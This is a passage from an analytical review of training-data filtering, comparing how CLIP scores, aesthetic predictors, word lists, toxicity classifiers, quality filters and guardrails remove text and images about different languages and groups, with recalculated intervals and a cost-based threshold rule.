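Pass rates differ most between languages. In a random sample of 100,000 captions, software identified 35.5% as English, and 48% of those passed. If 30% of the whole sample passed, as is usual, then only about 20% of the captions in other languages did, and filtering would raise the English share from 35.5% to about 57%.

The cause here is fairly clearly that OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so its text network handles other languages poorly. A precise Thai description of a temple can score lower than a vague English one. After English, the languages with the highest pass rates were Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese, which share an alphabet and many words with English. Languages that were rarer in the pool also tended to have lower pass rates.

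Hong and colleagues argue that LAION's multilingual data must be similarly skewed towards Western languages. They did not test this, and LAION used a different threshold for those captions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The audit also compared countries, using web addresses that end in a country code, the apparent location of servers, and lists of news sites. Non-Western countries had lower pass rates on all three measures. British and American news sites passed the filter more often than news sites elsewhere.

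Language accounts for much of the difference between countries. Among English captions alone, the gaps were much smaller, and some non-Western countries had high pass rates. A better multilingual model would therefore probably remove much, though not necessarily all, of the geographic bias.

### Alt-text habits as an explanation

Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rates, 20 percentage points ahead of the next category. These companies need accurate descriptions so that customers can find their photographs, and a filter that compares pictures with captions keeps pairs that match.

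This makes it more plausible that some gaps between groups come from differences between the websites where their pictures appear. If pictures of older women come more often from personal blogs with poor alt-text, and pictures of businessmen more often from stock-photo sites, the filter will keep a larger share of the pictures of businessmen even if CLIP scores both groups in the same way.

Hong and colleagues could not test this across the whole pool, but a smaller test could keep the picture's source constant, for example by comparing pass rates for men and women within a single stock-photo site, or by changing only the gender in a caption and its picture. If the gap disappeared, better alt-text would help more than a better filter.

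### Sexual captions that passed both filters

CommonPool's curators had already filtered captions and images for sexual content. To see what remained, Hong and colleagues used a commercial service to categorise the source websites of about 400,000 image-caption pairs. The service labelled the sources of 4,104 pairs as NSFW, which includes pornography, violence and extremism. The CLIP filter kept 1,038 of those pairs, or 25%.

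A page on a pornographic website can contain harmless pictures, so the researchers read the 4,104 captions. They judged 211 to be sexually explicit, and 11 of those passed the CLIP filter. One of the 11 was about filming someone in the shower with a hidden camera. Five of the explicit captions used words such as "teen" or "schoolgirl", and the researchers decided not to look at the images.

The CLIP filter kept 5% of the explicit captions, compared with 30% of all pairs, although nobody designed it to remove them. This may be because pornographic sites often fill alt-text with search terms that describe the picture badly. The filter would not catch explicit captions that described their pictures accurately.

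Hong and colleagues scaled these counts up to all 12.8 billion pairs. Each caption in the sample represents 32,000 in the full pool, so 11 captions correspond to about 350,000. Their 95% confidence interval of 250,000 to 450,000 is too narrow for such a small count.

The chance variation in a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count. The square root of 11 is 3.3, and 3.3 × 32,000 is about 106,000. The published interval extends about that far on each side, so it covers one standard error, or roughly 68% confidence. A 95% interval would extend about twice as far, and for small counts it should also be lopsided, because a count cannot fall below zero.

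| | Count in sample | Estimate for the full pool | Published 95% interval | Recalculated 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit captions | 211 | 6.8 million | 6.3 to 7.2 million | 5.9 to 7.7 million |
| Explicit captions that passed CLIP | 11 | 350,000 | 250,000 to 450,000 | 180,000 to 630,000 |

Even the recalculated intervals are too narrow, because they treat the captions as independent. If several of the 11 came from the same website, the sample contains less information than 11 independent captions would.

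The correction matters little for the main conclusion, because even the lower end leaves well over 100,000 explicit captions in the filtered pool. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers counted only English captions from websites that the service had labelled NSFW. They did not count racist or otherwise hateful captions, so the audit provides much less evidence about the hatred the CLIP filter lets through than about what it removes.

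### Beauty scores

Developers of image generators often add another filter after CLIP to keep attractive pictures. LAION built a model for this, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, and used it to select about 1.2 billion images from LAION-5B. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on that selection.

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) compared the whole selection with the roughly 625,000 images that scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. Captions mentioning women were more likely than chance to be in this top group, while captions mentioning men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less likely. The top group had 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", but only 102 with "gay", 20 with "lesbian" and none with "non-binary".

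On gender, this is the reverse of what Hong and colleagues found for faces. A developer who applied both filters might get more even numbers of men and women, but the women might still not be a fair sample, because the second filter selects for looks. Taylor and colleagues interpret the result as a "male gaze", a term from art criticism for showing women as objects for men to look at. The predictor does not seem to favour nudity, at least in art. Of 1,923 nude paintings in an online collection, only three scored 6.5 or more, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits.

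The predictor also scored 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. None of the 6,191 works from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania or the 13,054 works of Islamic art reached 6.5, while 35 of the 2,289 European paintings did. Cultural bias is only part of the explanation, since all 30,011 Greek and Roman works also scored below 6.5. The predictor gives low scores to photographs of objects such as vases and statues, and some departments have few paintings.

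Its training data is a likely source of the cultural bias. Taylor and colleagues traced most of the ratings to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) warns that simple tests of these scorers with artificial images misjudge the size and direction of the bias. Taylor and colleagues avoided that problem by using real pictures. But pictures of different groups also differ in lighting, setting and style, so the study's results do not show how the score would change if only the person in the picture changed.

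### The successors to CLIP filtering

Newer methods still score pairs but change the scorer or the captions. *T-MARS* (2023) covers any writing in a picture before calculating the score. Otherwise, CLIP can match the words in the picture to the same words in its caption, so a banner reading "summer sale" scores well even though a model learns little from it about what things look like. A racist meme whose alt-text repeats its slogan would presumably score lower with *T-MARS* too, but the method was not designed for that purpose.

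*Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) uses a model to write new captions for pictures in CommonPool. This could keep harmless pictures that filters would otherwise remove only because of bad alt-text. But the new captions would carry any stereotypes the captioning model had learned.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) describes the datasets behind many current models. A data filtering network, or DFN, is a model trained to pick out good image-caption pairs, and developers have used it to build datasets of two and five billion pairs. MetaCLIP is instead meant to reproduce the make-up of OpenAI's unpublished training data by balancing captions across a long list of topics. Both methods have newer versions, DFNDR and MetaCLIP 2.

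No published audit seems to measure how often DFN or MetaCLIP keeps material about different groups. Researchers have instead tested the trained models, with mixed results. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) found the strongest biased associations in models trained on DFN data. Sarridis and colleagues, however, found that carefully selected data made models less likely to rely on misleading cues. Neither study can show which groups' material the filters removed, because a model's behaviour also depends on the images and captions that remain.

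The latest methods could make the problem harder to see. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) has a model select data for its own further training. The paper acknowledges that such a model tends to choose examples that confirm what it has already learned, which could favour "popular or hegemonic views". In the earlier example, a model that linked "nurse" with women would keep discarding correctly labelled female doctors, leaving fewer examples in each round that could weaken that link. To counter this tendency, the method mixes in other data, and the paper suggests filtering different groups to different degrees.

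## Several filters compared on the same web text

Most audits test a single filter, and they use different data, so their results are hard to compare. Two studies ran several filters over the same sentences from Common Crawl. The filters meant to remove harmful text flagged largely different sentences from one another, and the filters that removed the most text were not designed to detect harm.

### What developers report doing

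The first study, by Stranisci and Hardmeier, began with the survey of 55 technical reports. They chose most of the reports from public leaderboards that rank language models and sorted the developers' methods for keeping harmful text out of training data into eight kinds.

| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Train only on trusted collections | BERT |
| Document seeding | Collect pages by a rule, such as links that Reddit users upvoted | GPT-3 |
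| Quality filter | Keep text that resembles a reference | Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove text that a model classes as abusive | OLMo |
| Rules | Remove text that contains listed words | T5 |
| Address blocklist | Leave out listed websites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Ask people to choose sources or label examples | BLOOM |
| Safety policy | Apply the company's own rules | Gemini |

The reports for ten other models describe none of these strategies, which is more models than the survey lists under any single strategy. This is unsurprising for Alpaca and Zephyr, whose developers only trained existing models further. The developers of the other eight may have filtered their data without saying so.

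In Stranisci and Hardmeier's view, developers became more open about filtering and then less so. The developers of early models such as BERT did not consider harmful content in the training data. After *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* drew attention to the problem in 2021, some developers published their filters and the results. More recent reports tend to follow standard documentation templates but describe filtering only in general terms, and developers now put more effort into correcting a model's behaviour after its main training. In its Llama 3 report, for example, Meta describes detecting toxic text without removing it and using that information at a later stage.

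This account simplifies the history slightly, since the developers of C4 were already using a word list in 2019. One exception to the decline is Dolma, the dataset behind the first OLMo models. Its developers published their filters and checked their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. Stranisci and Hardmeier found few other attempts to check whether a filter was reducing any group's presence in the data.

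### Seven filters and four groups of people

They then tested seven filters themselves, using five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from the August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They used Wikidata to identify well-known people named in the documents, and found an average of 128,025 mentions per sample. The "post-colonial" groups include minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

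Two of the filters were word lists, one from Shutterstock and the other a version of HateBase, a collection of hate-speech terms. Three were toxicity classifiers: Perspective, profanity-check, and the classifier used for Dolma, which was trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. The last two were quality filters built like GPT-3's. One was trained to tell Wikipedia articles from random web pages. The other used OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from popular Reddit posts, in place of Wikipedia. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

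| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality (Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality (OpenWebText) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

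Four of the five harm filters removed less than 1% of the mentions of every group. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that these filters always remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men, but this is clearly true only of Shutterstock's list, the Dolma classifier and profanity-check. HateBase removed mentions of Western women less often than those of post-colonial men. Perspective removed mentions of all four groups at almost the same rate, and its slightly higher rate for Western women amounts to about four extra mentions removed per sample.

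The effect on the make-up of the data is also small. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions in an unfiltered sample. By these rates, Shutterstock's list would lower that to 21.2%. The OpenWebText quality filter, which does not target harmful content, would raise it to 24.7%, the largest change in the balance between men and women from any of the filters.

These figures probably understate how much a word list removes in practice. The researchers removed single sentences, whereas C4's developers dropped a whole page if it contained one listed word.

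Part of the gender gap comes from pornography. Among Western women, the harm filters removed "pornographic actor" more often than any other occupation, although it is not among the five most common occupations of the Western women in the samples. "Model" was similarly prominent among the post-colonial women removed. For men, the occupations removed were much the same as those in the samples. A developer might want to remove many of the sentences about pornographic actors. Nobody labelled the removed sentences, so the study cannot show how many removals were mistakes.

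### What the word lists matched

The five terms from Shutterstock's list that turned up most often were "sex", "porn", "nude", "ass" and "dick". Every sentence in the test named a well-known person, so some of the matches for "dick" may have been references to people such as Dick Cheney.

HateBase's five most frequent matches were "slave", "blacks", a slur for lesbians, "of white" and "married to". Researchers had refined this version of the list using tweets labelled as hateful, so ordinary phrases like the last two could have ended up on it because they were common in those tweets. A filter that uses the list would remove the sentence "She was married to the composer for thirty years" and any sentence containing "a glass of white wine".

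One of the two lists mostly matches sexual content, and the other mostly matches words connected with race, along with some ordinary phrases. A developer who replaced one with the other would change which pages are removed, not just how many.

### Classifiers that flag different sentences

The three toxicity classifiers also gave different results. The Dolma classifier flagged 2,649 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Perspective only 459. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences Perspective flagged, and the Dolma classifier flagged 77% of them. But profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences the Dolma classifier flagged.

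The two classifiers flagged about 950 of the same sentences, only a quarter of the roughly 3,860 that at least one of them flagged.

A difference in strictness cannot explain this. If two classifiers ranked sentences in the same order and differed only in their thresholds, the stricter one would flag everything the more lenient one did. Perspective comes fairly close to this pattern, so it may be mainly a more lenient version of the other two. Profanity-check flagged fewer sentences than the Dolma classifier, but the Dolma classifier passed more than half of the sentences profanity-check flagged, so the two must be responding to different features of the text.

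### Quality filters keep most of the toxic text

Developers sometimes hope that a quality filter will also remove abuse. To test whether it does, Stranisci and Hardmeier counted how many of the sentences flagged by the five harm filters would pass each quality filter.

| Quality filter | All sentences kept | Flagged sentences kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% |
| OpenWebText | 55% | 69.3% |

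For the Wikipedia filter, the study's text gives 93.5% where its table has 90.5%. The conclusion is the same with either number.

The researchers conclude that filtering for quality is no substitute for filtering for safety. In their figures, flagged sentences were even more likely to be kept than other sentences. Out of 1,000 sentences, 40 of them flagged, the OpenWebText filter would keep 550, including about 28 of the flagged ones, so the flagged share would rise from 4% to about 5%.

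This does not prove that quality filters concentrate hate speech. Every sentence containing the word "sex" counts as flagged here, so much of the flagged text that the filters keep may come from news reports or film reviews, which resemble the reference text. Much of what the filters remove could be dull but inoffensive, such as product lists.

### Whose writing counts as high quality

Quality filters affect representation because they remove so much text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. Where local house prices were twice as high, the average score was about one percentage point higher, and all the school and area characteristics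 combined explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

The subject of an article made much more difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. There was no detectable difference in scores between articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied whose pages filters remove. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where people describe themselves or their organisation, and ran ten quality filters and language detectors on another page from each site. Which pages scored well depended on the quality filter's reference text. When the researchers kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, a filter based on Reddit links kept 43% of the pages by game developers,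 and one based on Wikipedia kept 33% of those by sopranos. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score slightly lower.

Language detectors often gave low scores to English pages from Asia. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the low-scoring pages mixed languages, and the detectors misclassified others because they contained many local names.

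Two results may be surprising. Nearly all the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, even though organisations can afford editors. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with the scores of its pages.

Neither study explains why quality filters removed text about men more often in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test. A filter that scores politics and sport highly might be expected to favour text about men.

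Some newer filters use no reference collection. The classifier for the FineWeb-Edu dataset, one of 16 filters that *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested on African American Language, learned from a language model's ratings of how educational each page was. Its measure of quality is educational value instead of resemblance to Wikipedia, and that measure could have its own biases.

### Four filters and three guardrails

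The second comparison, a 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues, covers guardrails as well as filters. If a filter removes a topic from the training data, a guardrail could block it again when someone asks the finished system about it. The definitions of harm used in the seven filters and guardrails come from very different sources.

| System | Type | Source of its idea of harm |
|---|---|---|
| HateBase | Word list | Hate-speech terms, refined using labelled tweets |
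| Shutterstock | Word list | Words a photo company kept out of its search suggestions |
| Dolma | Classifier | Jigsaw's labelled comments |
| HateBERT | Classifier | Posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse |
| Llama-Guard | Guardrail | 14 categories based on Meta's usage policy |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 66 categories from a research benchmark |
| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | Alibaba's own categories |

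Qwen3Guard can also label a text "controversial", which the researchers counted as unsafe.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two systems will sometimes agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
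| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.60 |
| Shutterstock and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 |
| Shutterstock and MD-Judge | 0.50 |
| Llama-Guard and MD-Judge | 0.34 |
| Llama-Guard and Qwen3Guard | 0.30 |
| Shutterstock and Llama-Guard | 0.25 |

A 2012 list of rude words agreed with Qwen3Guard more closely than Llama-Guard did. This could mean that the guardrails also react to individual words. But the agreement could also come from sexual advertisements, which are common on the web and which a word list and a language model could both correctly flag.

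The other three filters agreed only weakly with the guardrails. Weak agreement was unavoidable for HateBERT, because at its default threshold it flagged only about one in every thousand of the sentences that at least one filter had flagged. If a guardrail flagged 40% of those sentences, including every one that HateBERT flagged, the kappa between them could still not exceed 0.003.

The guardrails also flagged different kinds of content in the 257,210 sentences that all four filters had passed. Three-quarters of MD-Judge's unsafe verdicts, the 2,948 sentences mentioned earlier, concerned toxicity or the way a group was represented. More than two-thirds of Llama-Guard's concerned intellectual property or privacy. Qwen3Guard's largest categories were non-violent crime and politically sensitive topics. Stranisci and colleagues describe all this as harm that the filters miss, but nobody designed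 the filters to detect copyright or privacy problems. Only the 2,948 sentences are evidence that the filters failed at their own task, and only to the extent that MD-Judge classified them correctly.

### Which groups the systems flag

The audit's main finding is that these systems flag marginalised groups more often than others. The table gives the four filters' rates among sentences that at least one of them flagged, with an added row for totals.

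| Filter | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBase | 3.5% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Shutterstock | 76.8% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 47.3% | 99.3% |
| Dolma | 20.5% | 23.0% | 25.5% | 23.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Total | 100.9% | 77.3% | 93.1% | 76.9% | 108.0% |

The study's figures for the filters do not support its conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups, especially transgender people. Of the filters, only Shutterstock's list flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, while HateBase and Dolma flagged them less often. The conclusion fits the guardrails better, since all three flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones.

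Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% of mentions of Central America, close to the rates for Llama-Guard and Shutterstock's list, while MD-Judge flagged 65.9%. The rates near 100% suggest that many of the sentences were near-copies, perhaps of a few advertisements posted on many pages. The study does not report how many sentences mentioned each region or how many were duplicates.

If every sentence was flagged by at least one filter, the percentages in each column should add up to 100% or more, but those in the cisgender column add up to only 77.3%. Sentences that no filter flagged may have been included by mistake. Removing them would raise Shutterstock's rate for cisgender mentions to at least 63% and shrink its gap with transgender mentions from 28 percentage points to about 14. The two sets also add up to 329,869 sentences, but the study gives a combined total of 308,308.

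Even without these errors, rates among flagged sentences could point to the wrong group, as an invented example shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences mentioning the group | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by any filter | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged by the word list | 150 | 200 |
| Word list's rate among flagged sentences | 75% | 50% |
| Word list's rate among all sentences | 1.5% | 2% |

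The word list removes more sentences about group B, although it seems harsher on group A if one looks only at flagged sentences. To find out which group loses more, an auditor needs the rate among all sentences, as in Stranisci and Hardmeier's study.

An even better measure is how often a filter flags sentences that people have judged harmless. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) measured this for five moderation services, including Perspective and a version of Llama Guard. They divided the false positive rate for text about each group by the overall rate. The services wrongly flagged text about seven of the nine groups more often than average, including women, LGBT people and disabled people, but also men and white people. The exceptions were straight people and Christians.

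This supports the view that the systems over-flag text about marginalised groups, but also suggests that almost any mention of identity can make text more likely to be flagged. The reasons varied by group. The services tended to associate text about disability with self-harm, and text about non-Christian religions with hate.

### What two readers would have kept

Two linguistics students judged 500 of the audit's sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and a slightly larger share of those that the guardrails flagged.

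The 88.5% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much of what filters remove is harmless, because the sample favoured sentences on which the systems disagreed and so under-represented clear cases. The students also had to weigh the harm of keeping each sentence against the harm of removing it, which may have made them more reluctant to remove sentences than if they had only judged whether each one was toxic.

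The students agreed with each other on 85% of their decisions, with a kappa of 0.46. These figures imply a chance agreement of 72%, which is high because both students usually chose to keep the sentence. If they removed sentences equally often, each removed only about 17% of the 500. They would therefore have kept most of any selection of these sentences, whether or not a filter had flagged them. Comparing the shares of flagged and unflagged sentences they kept would be more informative, but the study does not give the share for unflagged sentences.

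The students' reasons are more informative than the percentage. The researchers grouped the reasons into categories, and the table lists the largest, with the number of sentences in each.

| Subject | Reason to remove | Sentences | Reason to keep | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as goods | 41 | Makes sex workers visible | 22 |
| Race | Racialised objectification | 32 | Represents a group | 37 |
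| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | Expresses a political view | 54 |
| Risk | Encourages risky behaviour | 35 | Gives practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Hate speech or discrimination | 14 | First-person testimony | 16 |

Some of the flags were plain mistakes. The Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts by scraping off a little skin, which a student wanted to keep for people with warts. Systems also flagged a review that described a lesbian character and a drag queen apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera.

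In other cases, the students responded in opposite ways to similar sentences. They marked an advertisement for "camgirls" for removal because it objectified sex workers, but one of them worried that removing the advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad would leave some sex workers unrepresented. The categories are also open to question, since the study's example of racialised objectification is an escort's advertisement that, as quoted, does not mention race.

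### Different definitions of harm

The filters differ by subject, and each finds the kind of harm that its makers had in mind or that their examples contained. Shutterstock's list mostly finds sexual words, HateBase finds words about race, and Llama-Guard often finds copyright and privacy problems. If the filters were all built to detect the same thing and only made random mistakes, their results would not differ by subject in this way.

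Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested this more directly in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They combined the names of 125 groups with set phrases to make more than 1.3 million sentences, and gave the same sentences to seven moderation systems. Some sentences paired a slur with praise, in the form "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was racial, especially against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave hate scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14, well below its flagging threshold of about 0.40.

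Both responses are defensible, since one treats a slur as hateful wherever it appears and the other judges the sentence as a whole. The systems also disagreed about praise for members of the "alt-right", which Mistral's moderation service scored 0.96 for hate and GPT-4o scored 0. These models are now old, and newer ones may score such praise differently, but their makers still have to decide whether praising a hateful group is hate speech.

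A narrow definition can also make a system look better than it is. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that the version of Llama-Guard used in the 2026 audit was good at detecting hateful and toxic text but missed most stereotypes. Its F1 score was 90 out of 100 on one dataset and 0 on two others. A developer who used it to check a filtered dataset could get a reassuring result even if the dataset still contained stereotypes.

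Only some of the disagreement is about definitions. A developer can delete "married to" from the list without first deciding what counts as harm, because nobody thinks the phrase is hate speech. Whether to keep the advertisement from Hyderabad, however, depends on whether one gives more weight to how it portrays sex workers or to their absence from the data.

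## The trade-off between catching more and removing too much

Hateful documents are rare, so a filter with apparently low error rates can still remove far more harmless text than hateful text. Suppose 3,500 of a million documents (0.35%) are hateful. A filter with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% removes 2,800 of them and misses 700. It also removes 19,930 of the 996,500 harmless documents, so about 12% of the documents it removes are hateful.

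The 0.35% is close to the rate that Birhane and colleagues estimated, using a classifier, for captions in LAION-2B-en. Other measurements vary widely. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) cites a finding that 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored at least 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective. For C4, *What's In My Big Data?* reports 0.01% with a word list and 5.75% with a classifier. The filter in the example would have a precision of 0.4% if the true rate were 0.01%, and 71% if it were 5.75%. To work out a filter's precision, a developer therefore needs to know both its error rates and how much of the data is harmful, which depends on the definition of harm.

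### Stricter and looser thresholds

The table shows what might happen to the same million documents at three thresholds. The recall and false positive rates are invented.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Hateful, removed | Hateful, missed | Harmless, removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 50% | 0.2% | 1,750 | 1,750 | 1,993 | 47% |
| Middle | 80% | 2% | 2,800 | 700 | 19,930 | 12% |
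| Strict | 95% | 10% | 3,325 | 175 | 99,650 | 3% |

Stricter thresholds catch more hateful documents but also remove more harmless ones. Moving from the loose threshold to the middle one removes 17 extra harmless documents for every extra hateful one, and moving from the middle to the strict one removes 152. The ratio rises because the most obvious hate gets the highest scores, while the rest scores in the same range as a lot of harmless text.

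Real filters can also remove a lot of text at strict settings. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), a toxicity filter on C4 kept 98% of the data at a threshold of 0.95, 76% at 0.5 and 61% at 0.3. Most of the 39% removed at the strictest setting was probably harmless, since that much of C4 is unlikely to be abusive.

Tightening the threshold may also make a filter more biased. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* used Perspective thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and warns that Jigsaw had focused its bias reduction on higher scores. Loosening a threshold that applies to every dialect does not necessarily help either. *How AI Fails* (2025) compared a toxicity model's scores for posts in African American English and standard American English. The false positive rate was higher for African American English at every threshold except the extremes, where a filter removes everything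 or nothing.

### Why a perfect filter removes unequal shares

Removing 2% of a dataset's harmless documents would hardly matter if the losses were spread evenly. To see how they fall on a particular group, let *h* be the share of documents mentioning the group that are hateful. The share of the group's material that a filter removes, *R*, is then

*R* = *h* × recall + (1 − *h*) × false positive rate

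The first part is hateful material that the filter removes correctly, and the second is over-removal. The table applies the formula to 10,000 documents about each of two invented groups. People often attack group A online but seldom attack group B. In the last column, the classifier has also learned to treat group B's name as a sign of abuse.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B, biased classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
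| Hateful documents | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Hateful, removed | 800 | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless, removed | 180 | 198 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 2% | 9.1% |
| Share of all documents removed | 9.8% | 2.8% | 9.8% |

In the first two columns, the filter removes 3.5 times as large a share of the material about group A as of the material about group B, although it treats harmless documents about both groups alike. A perfect filter would remove 10% of the material about group A and 1% of the material about group B, which is even more unequal, so unequal removal doesn't prove that a filter is making errors. Equal removal can also hide unfair treatment. In the last column, an audit of pass rates would find 90.2% for both groups and miss that the filter wrongly removes harmless documents about group B more than four times as often as those about group A.

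An auditor who can estimate *h* roughly can still use pass rates to find errors. A filter can't remove more hateful documents than there are, so if *R* is larger than *h*, at least the difference must be over-removal. The false positive rate is then at least (*R* − *h*) ÷ (1 − *h*). For example, the word list used for C4 removed 42% of the pages in African American English. Even if a quarter of those pages had been pornographic or hateful, the list would have removed at least about 23% of the harmless ones.

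Unequal false positive rates are much better evidence, because they show that a filter wrongly removes harmless material about one group more often, but they do not show why. Wang and Song found that MiniMax misjudged sentences that quote hate to condemn it about equally often for every group. But people probably write more such sentences about groups that are often attacked. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 15.6% of harmless sentences that quote hate, as MiniMax did, and 1% of other harmless sentences. If quotations make up 20% of the harmless sentences about one group and 2% of those about another, the false positive rates will be 3.9% and 1.3%. The whole gap would come from the filter's difficulty with quotations rather than from its response to the groups' names.

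### The cost rule

Whether a stricter threshold is worth its price depends on how bad each error is. Let *C_r* be the cost of removing a harmless document and *C_k* the cost of keeping a harmful one. Correct decisions cost nothing. If a document has a probability *q* of being harmful, removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *C_r*, and keeping it has an expected cost of *q* × *C_k*. Removing it is better if

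(1 − *q*) × *C_r* < *q* × *C_k*

which rearranges to

*q* > *C_r* ÷ (*C_r* + *C_k*)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have downsides. If the two errors are equally bad, the developer should remove documents more than 50% likely to be harmful. If keeping a harmful document is nine times as bad as removing a harmless one, the threshold falls to 10%. In the earlier table, moving from the middle threshold to the strict one is worthwhile only if keeping a hateful document is more than 152 times as bad as removing a harmless one.

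The rule requires real probabilities, so a developer has to correct the classifier's scores for how rare harmful text is on the web, as with Perspective's scores. Elkan shows how to do this. Of the Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw used, 9.6% were toxic, so the odds of toxicity were about 1 to 9. If 0.35% of web documents are harmful, the odds of harm are about 1 to 285, or 30 times lower. A score of 0.1 from a classifier trained on the comments then corresponds to a probability of about 0.4% that a web document is harmful.

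A developer who removes everything above 0.1 is therefore acting as if keeping a harmful document were about 270 times as bad as removing a harmless one. A developer who thinks it is nine times as bad should use a threshold of about 0.77. These numbers are rough because the correction assumes that harmful documents look the same in both collections, and that harmless documents do too, but web pages differ from Wikipedia comments in many other ways.

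### Who sets the costs

Developers rarely state these harms, and some choose thresholds for reasons that have little to do with either error. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on the dataset of that name, compares two thresholds for its filters for hateful and sexual text. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of the content, and a stricter threshold of 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9%. Small test models generally performed better with the stricter threshold. The developers still chose 0.4 because the stricter threshold would not have left enough text to reach their target size. They planned to collect more text and use stricter thresholds in future versions.

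OpenAI was more explicit about its priorities for the image generator DALL·E 2. According to *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company put removing all the bad data ahead of keeping all the good data, since it could fine-tune the model later. That amounts to a high *C_k* and a low *C_r*.

User complaints can lead a company to change these values. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on images filtered with LAION's NSFW classifier. The filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. A few weeks later, the company loosened the filter for version 2.1, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.98, according to Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*.

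In that case, the people affected by over-removal were customers, and the company heard from them. Someone whose photograph or health website a filter has removed will probably never find out. If the developer counts only the costs to its own business, it will set *C_r* too low for material that its customers don't miss.

The right weights for the two errors also depend on the product. A developer building a storytelling app for young children might reasonably treat keeping one hateful document as being as bad as losing 99 harmless ones, which gives a threshold of 1%. A hate-speech detector has to learn from hateful documents, so keeping them may be a benefit. In that case *C_k* is zero or negative, and the developer should not remove anything for being hateful. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, the models that were best at identifying toxic text were trained on C4 after an "inverse"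 filter had removed the 8% with the lowest toxicity scores.

No single threshold can suit both developers, which is a good reason to publish a dataset with its raw scores, as Birhane and colleagues recommend.

### Separate thresholds for different groups

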